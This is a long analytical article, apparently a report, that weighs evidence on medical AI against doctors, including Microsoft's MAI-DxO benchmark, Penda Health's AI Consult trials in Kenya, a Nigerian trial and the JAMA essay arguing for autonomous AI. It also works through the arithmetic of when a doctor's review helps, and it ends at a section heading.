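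If the panel asks a question or orders a test, a separate AI agent looks up the answer in the case record and releases only that information. The benchmark adds the estimated price of each test to a running total. The panel then revises its list of possible diagnoses and chooses its next step. For a patient with a fever and a swollen knee, the panel might ask about recent travel, learn of a camping trip, order a cheap blood test for Lyme disease before considering a costly scan, and stop once the result made the other explanations unlikely. The benchmark compares the panel's final diagnosis with the correct one.

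Counting the cost of tests matters because a program could otherwise reach the right answer by ordering every test. Brodeur raised a related worry about his own study in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, saying that a model may name the right illness but also recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. Price is a rough measure of that harm, because a cheap biopsy can do more damage than an expensive scan.

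### MAI-DxO against generalist physicians

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 NEJM cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference sources. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without those sources scored 22%. The fourfold lead that Medical Economics described comes from the 2025 preprint. MAI-DxO's lead over physicians with reference sources is smaller, at about 2.3 times their score.

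The Microsoft team also used 325 emergency cases in which the hospital later admitted the patient. MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on these, 1.7 times the physicians' 46.8%. Each set has hundreds of cases, so the margin of error on the system's scores is about four points either way, and chance in the selection of cases cannot explain such large gaps.

It is harder to say whether the comparison was fair. The NEJM chooses puzzling cases, which often involve diseases that a generalist may never see. In a hospital, such patients would normally go to a specialist or a team, but Microsoft did not compare its system with either. An LLM has a particular advantage on these cases because it has read about thousands of rare diseases. The emergency cases are more typical of what doctors see, and the physicians did better on them while MAI-DxO did slightly worse.

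Some of the NEJM cases may also have been in the models' training data. The emergency cases are less likely to have been, because they come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database that researchers must apply to use. MAI-DxO led by more than 30 points on the emergency cases, which is good evidence that its advantage did not come merely from memorized published answers.

The orchestrator contributed less to the accuracy than the headlines suggest. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5, working alone from a short prompt, got 78.9% of the NEJM cases right. The orchestrator added only about four points, though it also cut the estimated cost of testing by about $3,000 per case, from about $8,400. On the emergency cases, it did not notably improve accuracy or reduce cost.

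The panel helped weaker models more. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, rose from 46.4% to almost 69%. Without the panel, it still scored ten points higher than the physicians with reference sources. A small, cheap model is unlikely to be a better doctor than a practising generalist in most respects, so the gap probably has more to do with the kind of case than with the physicians.

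Inc. Russia reports an odder result for GPT-5.5, a newer model. On the NEJM cases, it scored 72% alone, lower than its predecessor, and almost 87% with the panel. On the emergency cases, it scored about 85% with or without the panel. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on how researchers set up the test, and a newer model does not automatically do better with the same setup.

Microsoft also reports that the tests MAI-DxO ordered would have cost between a third and a half as much as those the physicians ordered. These are estimates from a simulation in which the physicians worked alone on unusually baffling cases. A generalist who is stuck may order many tests there, when in practice they would call a colleague.

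### Where doctors did better

Experienced doctors still outperformed AI in a large skin cancer test led by Julien Anriot and Luc Thomas and published in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026. According to Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), 652 physicians and three AI systems sorted lesions into nine categories, using a set of 1,117 cases chosen to include rare and atypical tumours.

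Dermatologists with more than ten years' experience were right 74.2% of the time. The best AI, an image model called PanDerm, was close behind at 72.2%, about the same as dermatologists with three to ten years' experience and well above beginners, who scored 59.1%. An older type of image-recognition program scored only 56.7%. Experienced dermatologists are a much harder comparison for an AI than generalists facing a specialist's puzzle.

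PanDerm did better than the physicians at the simpler task of separating benign lesions from malignant ones, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 against 0.65 for the physicians overall. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, and specificity, the share of harmless lesions correctly cleared. PanDerm's specificity was 94%, so its sensitivity must have been about 70%, which means it missed about three cancers in ten. The physicians caught more cancers but raised many more false alarms.

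Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Among 1,000 lesions, of which 50 are cancers, PanDerm would miss 15 cancers and raise 57 false alarms. Physicians with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 50%, which would also average 0.65, would miss only 10 cancers but raise 475 false alarms, many of which would lead to a needless biopsy. Balanced accuracy ranks PanDerm first because it gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, but a patient might well weigh a missed melanoma more heavily than a false alarm.

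PanDerm's accuracy on the nine categories fell from 72.2% to 66.3% when the researchers added ordinary clinical photographs and details about the patient. They attributed the drop partly to the photographs, which were more complex than those in its training data. Doctors generally find a patient's history useful, and a system that becomes less accurate when given it would have trouble in a clinic. The study was also limited because most of the readers were French and few patients had darker skin.

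LLMs also have a weakness that a single accuracy figure can hide. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) summarises a *JAMA Network Open* study by Arya Rao and colleagues, which found that LLMs were good at the final diagnosis but poorer at the differential. The study may have measured something different from the tests in which o1's lists scored highly, which would explain why the results seem to conflict. A list can pass one test by including the right illness, yet leave out others that a doctor would need to rule out. That would be consistent with o1 not showing a clear lead on dangerous illnesses.

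Easy cases can hide a difference between doctors and AI, just as hard cases can exaggerate it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, specialists correctly diagnosed 92% of emergency cases, and three versions of ChatGPT 97% to 99%. The paper concludes that there is no clear evidence that the models are better. When doctors are right nine times out of ten, there isn't much room to outperform them. Across these studies, doctors' scores range from 22% to 92%, mainly because the cases and the rules differ.

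### Records, actors and real visits

Even an untidy hospital record contains a lot of human work. A nurse has decided which of the patient's complaints to write down, and a doctor has pressed on the abdomen and noted where it hurt. An AI that reads the record starts from their judgement and cannot examine the patient for anything they missed.

The problem gets worse when the AI can order tests, because the record only has results for tests the patient had. In the 2025 preprint, the AI agent that held the record made up a plausible result whenever one was missing. This lets the exercise continue without hinting that a test was irrelevant, but the result doesn't come from a real patient. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) also points out that an agent retrieving facts from a file is a poor imitation of a conversation with a patient. Patients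 forget things, misunderstand questions and sometimes lie about how much they drink.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* extends this kind of test from diagnosis to treatment. It compares the decisions of an AI agent called MIRA with the records of real hospital patients, including their tests in the first 24 hours, their operations and their drugs. The comparison covers much more of a doctor's work than diagnosis alone, but it counts what the hospital did as the right answer. If the hospital missed something or gave a drug out of habit, a better decision by the agent could lower its score.

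The study also compares MIRA with ten physicians in two groups. The first consisted of four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years in practice. The second had six members, including one who had only just passed the licensing examination and a radiologist with 12 years' experience. Outperforming the second group would be a much smaller achievement. All ten worked under the same conditions as MIRA, which was fair in one sense but left them without access to the patient or their colleagues.

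Tests of AMIE, Google's LLM system for interviewing patients, restore some of the conversation missing from recorded cases. In early tests, actors played patients and typed their answers into a chat window, and AMIE diagnosed the illnesses they portrayed more accurately than primary care doctors did. But actors know their script, and few doctors normally take a history by typing. Inc. Russia reports that in October 2026 Google published a study with Beth Israel in *The Lancet* of AMIE in real urgent-care visits, where doctors watched the conversations live.

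Much of this research uses patients or records from Beth Israel, a large teaching hospital in a rich city. The 76 emergency patients were treated there, and Microsoft's emergency cases and the MIRA study both draw on the MIMIC databases, which consist of its records. Microsoft has also chosen the hospital for its next study. A model that reads Beth Israel's notes well might do worse with notes from a rural clinic, where staff record less and patients have different diseases.

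In Microsoft's planned study, patients who consent will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of the doctors. Microsoft has not said when the study will start, but Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expects major deployments of the technology in 2027. He has called the results so far a step towards "medical superintelligence". The study would show how well the system assesses real patients, but as long as doctors make the decisions, it cannot show whether patients would recover more often if they followed the system's advice.

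## A trial with patients in Kenyan clinics

Researchers have to follow patients after they leave the clinic to learn whether an AI makes them healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed 9,691 patients in Kenya. It was one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes and not only clinicians' performance, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

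The trial took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private network. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In Kenya, officers often have no senior colleague to ask.

### How AI Consult checks the notes

Penda's tool, AI Consult, works inside the electronic medical record. When an officer finishes typing in one of the main fields, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of Kenyan treatment guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Red marks a serious concern, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can keep the original plan whatever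 the colour.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case from after the trial. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent him home.

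### The earlier study at Penda

Penda had first tested the tool with OpenAI, which paid for the study. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda ran the study as a quality-improvement project using its routine records, and clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Independent doctors then read a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had used AI. After an initial period of getting the tool into regular use, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

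Those reductions are relative. In absolute terms, the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in one in 14. This implies that the doctors reviewing the notes found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool, and a treatment error in more than half. They were strict graders, and when two of them read the same notes, they agreed only modestly more often than chance about whether there was an error.

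Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That gap could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

The reduction in errors also depended on management. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them.

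### Treatment failure within 14 days

The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. A statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. Officers kept the same assignment throughout because they could apply what they learned from the tool to later patients, even when working without it.

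The researchers needed an outcome that would suit both a baby with a fever and an adult with back pain. Deaths and hospital admissions matter most, but there were only 33 in the trial, and a measure for a single disease would have left out most patients. They therefore chose treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a life-threatening event. Interviewers who did not know which group the patient was in phoned on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event. The measure combines outcomes with errors of process, since a wrong prescription counts as a failure even if the patient recovers.

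The researchers analysed 9,347 patients, leaving out those whom they could not reach or who had seen several officers. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). When the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the AI, so the adjusted result favoured AI Consult while the raw failure rates favoured treatment without it.

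The likely reason is that officers with and without AI Consult were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI Consult saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose treatment fails for 2.5% of patients with AI and 3% without it at a busy clinic, and for 0.8% and 1% at a quiet one. If officers with AI see three-quarters of their patients at the busy clinic and the others see half of theirs there, the overall failure rates are about 2.1% with AI and 2.0% without, even though officers with AI do better at both clinics.

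The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it relies on a statistical model and only about 12 failures per clinic. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which matches the adjusted odds ratio, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

### What the trial could detect

The adjusted result is compatible with anything from almost halving treatment failures to slightly increasing them. Agweyu and colleagues write that AI assistance "did not reduce treatment failure", but the result supports only the weaker claim that they did not find a reduction.

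The researchers had planned the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. They also took into account that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. Under their assumption, 9,347 patients provide about as much information as 6,200 patients with unrelated results. The table uses the same assumptions for smaller benefits, with a failure rate of 2% without AI, or 94 failures among 4,700 patients.

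| True failure rate with AI | Expected failures among 4,700 patients | Chance that a trial of this size would detect the benefit | Patients needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% (half as many failures) | 47 | About 90% | About 7,000 |
| 1.5% (a quarter fewer) | 70 | About 32% | About 32,000 |
| 1.74% (13% fewer) | 82 | About 12% | About 130,000 |

The last row uses the fall in treatment errors from the earlier study. If every treatment failure were due to such an error, and all errors were equally likely to cause one, 13% fewer errors would mean 13% fewer failures. Even on these generous assumptions, the trial would have had only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the benefit. The two Penda studies therefore do not contradict each other. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000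 people, close to the figure in the table.

The evidence on safety is also imprecise. Fourteen patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or went to hospital, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. But the confidence interval runs from 70% lower odds of death or hospitalization with AI to almost double the odds. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely and found no sign of harm, but it could not rule out a modest benefit or rare harms.

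### Better notes, similar treatment

A panel of six family doctors also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for completeness. Each of these differences is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The specific actions that the researchers counted changed much less. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, officers handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with AI and 46% without it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they checked with AI and 5.5% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. But antibiotics cost about 15 cents less per patient with AI, which more than covered the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

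The panel judged the record, and officers could copy the AI's suggestions into it, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than in the care. A study in Nigeria was designed to separate the two.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 21 community health workers at two clinics in the city of Kano. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving comments from an LLM. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient independently, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients whose symptoms suggested those conditions.

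The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and said in 95% of cases that the LLM helped them provide better care. But the doctors who had met the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the error rate in the revised plans was only about one percentage point lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. Revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a necessary drug, though they included more useless tests. For instance, the LLM's comments led to 27 extra anaemia tests, only one of which was positive.

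University doctors who read the notes for 59 of these patients found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans than in the originals. The clinic doctors' ratings for the same patients differed by less than four points between the two sets of plans. Tidier notes may have misled the university doctors. But they also had more training, and much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The university doctors gave more credit for treating it, and they may have been right about its long-term benefits. The study cannot resolve the disagreement, because every patient received the clinic doctor's treatment and nobody acted on the AI's advice.

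Abaluck and colleagues also checked whether health workers could tell good advice from bad. Of the changes the LLM recommended, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's. Of the changes the health workers adopted, 58% did, so their judgement filtered out little of the unhelpful advice. Giving the LLM the doctor's own description of the patient's symptoms helped only a little, which suggests that poor notes were not the main problem.

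### People who ask a chatbot themselves

If clinicians weaken the AI's advice, patients might do better by consulting it directly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and what to do. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to rely on other sources.

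The chatbots did not help people make better decisions than methods such as an internet search, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026). The research group's website tells people that they are better off with a search or their own judgement, but a finding of no advantage would not support that advice.

The researchers also read 30 of the conversations, in which people often gave the chatbots incomplete or incorrect information and the chatbots sometimes gave misleading answers (Nature Asia, 2026). Tests on recorded cases avoid the first problem. However, the participants were not ill, and a person in pain might describe their own symptoms more fully, or less clearly, than somebody else's.

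### From a better process to a better outcome

The physician Sumant Ranji takes the Kenyan trial as a warning in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. He was replying to the *JAMA* essay that predicted AI alone would soon provide the best care. Hospitals have spent decades trying to improve care by measuring processes, and Ranji argues that the results have been mixed. Some processes are closely linked to patients' recovery, but hospitals adopted others on weak evidence. These measures also tend to miss trust, communication and unintended harm. Most studies in which AI outperforms doctors measure processes, often with simulated patients. Ranji therefore wants comparisons in real care before anyone concludes that AI should replace clinicians.

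His general point is sound, but the trial supports it less firmly than he suggests. He writes that AI "did not affect" treatment failure, but the trial was too small to show that. It also compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it, so it is not direct evidence about AI working alone.

There are ordinary reasons why better decisions might not show up in patients' health. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many primary care patients have illnesses that get better without much treatment. Outcome measures can also be misleading. In the earlier Penda study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were happier when they got the drugs they expected. An AI that stopped unnecessary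 antibiotics could therefore make a clinic's results look worse.

GPT-4o was already an old model, and newer systems do far better on recorded cases. Penda chose it partly for its speed, since a warning is of little use once the officer has explained the plan to the patient. But bad advice does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. That review could not show how many dangers the model missed, and a newer model might help more with those.

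Officers were also free to ignore the advice. They followed it fully in only 20% of the reviewed cases and partly in another 57%, and the panel thought 72% of their decisions about following it were unjustified. The trial had no coaching or incentives like those that worked in the earlier study. So the tool might do more good if officers took its advice more often. But they would then also need to recognise the 4% of red alerts that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate, and the Nigerian health workers were poor at choosing which advice to follow. Some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult just before the trial and learned from it, which would also shrink the difference between the groups.

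Finally, the trial followed patients for only 14 days. The heart defect that Njeri found might not have caused visible trouble in that time, and untreated high blood pressure can take years to do its damage. Longer follow-up could reveal the benefits of treating such conditions, but only if officers with the tool treated more of the patients who needed treatment. For high blood pressure, there is no sign that they did. They started treatment for 23 of 2,799 adults, while officers without the tool did so for 36 of 2,783.

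## The proposal to let medical AI work without a doctor

When clinicians ignore good advice from an AI, a clinic can coach them, as Penda did before the Kenyan trial. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla would go further and, for some tasks, take the clinician out. They made the case in *JAMA* in August 2026, in an essay called *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*

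### The argument and its authors

The essay begins with five tasks that doctors do mainly by thinking: taking a patient's history, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Emanuel and his co-authors argue that generative AI already equals or outperforms licensed doctors at all five.

Their evidence includes the Microsoft and insulin studies described earlier. They also cite 159 consultations with actors, in which Google's AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment 90% of the time and primary care physicians did so 37% of the time, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Medical Economics reports another comparison, in which OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. That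 gap depends heavily on how answers are scored. When physicians could search for information and list ten possible illnesses, they included the right one in 44.4% of the same 302 cases.

According to the essay, if AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, it is also better than the two together. Having a doctor correct the AI would then probably make care worse, whether the doctor approved each decision or only monitored the AI and stepped in when needed.

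They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose skill. They conclude that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. They exclude radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed doctors, and accept that surgery and childbirth still need people. They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that a few recent studies found doctors did as well as AI or better, for instance on cases with atypical features.

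"Ready" here means able, not permitted. Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that Emanuel thinks nobody has yet settled how to regulate autonomous AI, who is liable for its mistakes or how to pay for it. Emanuel argues that these gaps also partly explain why so few studies have tested AI in real care.

The essay treats old evidence unevenly. According to epocrates, it dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is a fair reason to doubt that the meta-analysis describes current systems. But the most striking trial behind the essay's claim about supervision used GPT-4, which is also out of date, so it may be an equally poor guide to how doctors would work with a current model.

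Two of the four authors could profit if their advice were followed. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that Vinod used to tell Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035, and that Emanuel dismissed this as nonsense. About a year before the essay, Emanuel reconsidered and asked Vinod to help him examine the idea, and Vinod suggested adding Neal.

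The oncologist Vinay Prasad thinks critics make too much of the Khoslas' business interests, since most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. He would welcome a rebuttal by somebody without a conflict of interest, if the journal did the same for drugs and devices. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who do not share the Khoslas' interests, say they did the literature review themselves. The Khoslas' interests are a reason to check which studies the argument leaves out, though they do not make it wrong.

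### When review helps

Whether a reviewer helps depends partly on three probabilities. Suppose the AI gives the right answer with probability a, and a doctor reviews every answer. When the AI is wrong, the doctor corrects its answer with probability r. When the AI is right, the doctor replaces its answer with a wrong one with probability w.

After review, the right answers are those that the doctor left alone, a(1 − w), plus the errors that the doctor fixed, (1 − a)r. Accuracy is therefore

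a + (1 − a)r − aw.

Review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)r is greater than aw.

An AI that is right 90% of the time would make 100 errors in 1,000 patients. A doctor who catches 30% of errors (r = 0.3) would fix 30 of them. If the doctor also changes 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones (w = 0.05), that adds 45 errors, and accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. If the doctor does this to only 2% of right answers, that adds 18 errors, and accuracy rises to 91.2%. A doctor who catches the same share of errors can therefore help or harm, depending on a difference of three percentage points in how often they overrule right answers.

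Review by a doctor becomes harder to justify as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right answers that the doctor could change to wrong ones. The table shows the largest share of right answers that a doctor who catches 30% of errors could change to wrong ones for review to still be worthwhile.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Errors fixed per 1,000 patients | Highest share of right answers the doctor can spoil before accuracy falls |
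|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 12.9%, or about 1 in 8 |
| 90% | 30 | 3.3%, or 1 in 30 |
| 99% | 3 | 0.3%, or 1 in 330 |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,330 |

Emanuel illustrated this point to Southwick with an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. The better the AI, he said, the more likely it is that a doctor who overrules it is making a mistake. This is true if doctors go on overruling it as often as before, but a doctor who knows that the AI is wrong once in a thousand cases could object only to glaring mistakes. A doctor who never objects leaves accuracy unchanged. The formula therefore shows that review of a very accurate system achieves little unless the reviewer is extremely selective, but not that review must eventually do harm.

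#### Rare but dangerous errors

Some errors do more harm than others, as with missed melanomas and false alarms, so a doctor's review can reduce total harm even when it lowers accuracy. In the earlier example, the doctor fixed 30 of the AI's 100 errors and added 45. Suppose that 10 of the 100 errors were dangerous, such as sending home a patient with a heart attack, and that each did 50 times as much harm as an ordinary error. Without review, the total harm is 590 units (10 × 50, plus 90). If the doctor catches 30% of both kinds, review prevents 3 dangerous errors and 27 ordinary ones, or 177 units of harm. If all 45 new errors are ordinary, they add 45 units, so total harm falls by 22%.

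However, this result depends on how many of the doctor's 45 new errors are dangerous. If just 3 were, they would add 192 units, and review would do slightly more harm than good.

#### Reviewing only the hard cases

The doctor doesn't have to review every case either. Suppose the AI can sort the 1,000 patients into 800 easy cases, in which it makes 20 errors, and 200 hard ones, in which it makes 80. The doctor who wrongly changes 5% of the AI's right answers would fix 6 errors and introduce 39 new ones among the easy cases, but would fix 24 and introduce only 6 among the hard ones. Accuracy would rise to 91.8% if the doctor reviewed only the hard cases, while reviewing every case would lower it to 88.5%.

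This arrangement works only if the AI can tell which cases are hard. A system that is confidently wrong would leave its worst mistakes among the cases nobody checks. Even so, there are more options than the two the essay contrasts, AI alone and AI with a supervising doctor. According to TecnoAndroid, Curai itself keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases.

### Studies of doctors working with AI

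The essay's main evidence that supervision does harm is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Medical Economics reports that adding AI improved people's performance when they were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better. Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues, who did the analysis, also found that teams of people and AI generally outperformed people working alone. So a hospital that gave its doctors AI would probably improve its results, even if the AI alone would do even better.

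People can produce this pattern without being especially bad partners. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a doctor is right 70% of the time, settling every disagreement by tossing a coin would make them right 80% of the time, better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone. For the pair to outperform the AI, the doctor must usually defer to it and object mainly when it is wrong. The chess experiments with simulated teams showed how hard that is for a weaker partner.

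The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of clinicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. This supports the proposal less strongly than it seems to, because the teams may have done just as well as the AI. In that case, a hospital might still prefer to have a doctor there.

The size of the gap varies between trials. Ethan Goh and colleagues ran two trials with GPT-4, one with 50 doctors on diagnosis and one with 92 on patient management. The second used the five cases on which o1 later did so well. In another trial, 20 doctors used a version of Google's PaLM 2 model on the 302 difficult cases mentioned above. Everett and colleagues tested a more structured arrangement with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed.

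| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| PaLM 2, right illness among ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett, diagnosis | 75% | 82% if the doctor went first, 85% if the AI did | 90% |

Doctors with AI scored below AI alone every time, but the gap ranged from 16 points to less than one. In Goh's diagnosis trial, the researchers wrote the instructions for the AI when it worked alone, while the doctors had to write their own. Some of the 16 points may therefore reflect inexperience with chatbots, which training could reduce. In Everett's trial, the gap was not statistically significant. How doctors and AI work together seems to matter a good deal, and it is too early to conclude that doctors always lower the score.

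None of these trials tested exactly the arrangement the essay opposes, in which a doctor approves or rejects each of the AI's decisions. The doctors also worked from the same written case as the AI, and a reader commenting on Prasad's post argues that this left them no facts to correct. In a clinic, a doctor might notice that the patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest, or that the record lists a drug the patient stopped taking years ago. That could raise r well above its value in the written cases, though nobody has yet measured by how much.

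Combining opinions by a fixed rule can work better than asking one party to review the other. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites a Max Planck study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on about 2,100 written cases. Groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of the doctors, but groups that combined doctors and AI were more accurate than either alone, because doctors and AI made different mistakes. This is a direct exception to the essay's rule, but it doesn't show that a single doctor with a veto would help, since the study pooled independent diagnoses statistically and no doctor made the final decision.

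The strongest evidence from real patients comes from an online service at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group. An AI interviewed patients by chat and recommended treatment before a physician saw them. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that the AI's recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of 461 cases and the physicians' in 67.1%. Emanuel and Baker-Butler point out that the physicians did worse even though they had access to the AI's recommendations.

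The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations, but the researchers could not tell whether they had looked at them, so the study may largely compare AI with doctors working alone. The graders also knew which recommendations came from the AI. The study does show that the AI could gather enough information from real patients to recommend sensible treatment, at least for the common complaints that people bring to an online clinic. It does not show whether patients would have recovered faster on the AI's advice.

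### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and deskilling

Reviewers can trust the machine too much or too little. Too much trust, called automation bias, lowers r because doctors let the machine's errors through. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate, raises w. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies have found algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

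Berz describes research suggesting that people make different mistakes depending on how they use a machine. They tend to prefer human judgement when choosing whether to hand a decision over to a machine, but tend to check its work less carefully when it only advises them. A rule that a doctor must approve every AI decision could therefore lead to doctors approving nearly everything. This would do little harm to accuracy, but patients would believe they had a safeguard that barely existed.

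People can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a computer that is right. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe how staff at Alton Towers, an amusement park in England, overrode a roller coaster's computerised safety system in 2015, and five people were seriously injured. They found little documentation of similar cases in medicine, where the harm is harder to see. If a doctor rejects good advice from an AI and the patient gets worse, the decline may look like the ordinary course of the illness.

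Doctors would have to avoid both mistakes while doing their other work. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), the business professor Christopher Myers and two co-authors argue that assistive AI can put an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians, partly because health care organisations are adopting it faster than lawmakers can regulate it. Myers sees this as a problem with how hospitals introduce AI. Emanuel and his co-authors could cite the same burden as a reason to stop asking doctors to supervise AI.

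Deskilling, the loss of skill at a task that a machine has taken over, could make supervision worse over time. The best-known medical evidence comes from a study of colonoscopies by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

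A drop of six percentage points is large, but the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Patients may have differed between the two periods, and doctors may have been busier in the second. The study also covered only a few months and a visual skill, so it is weak evidence that doctors who use chatbots will forget how to diagnose. The evidence is still enough to take the risk seriously, and hospitals could check for lost skill by having doctors regularly work without AI.

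Deskilling also weakens the essay's proposal. If doctors lose their skills, AI alone will look better by comparison, but the health system will have nobody to take over when AI is unavailable. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can treat patients without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks, but it is unclear how they would stay skilled if AI did most of the work the rest of the time.

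### The replies of the American Medical Association and Robert Wachter

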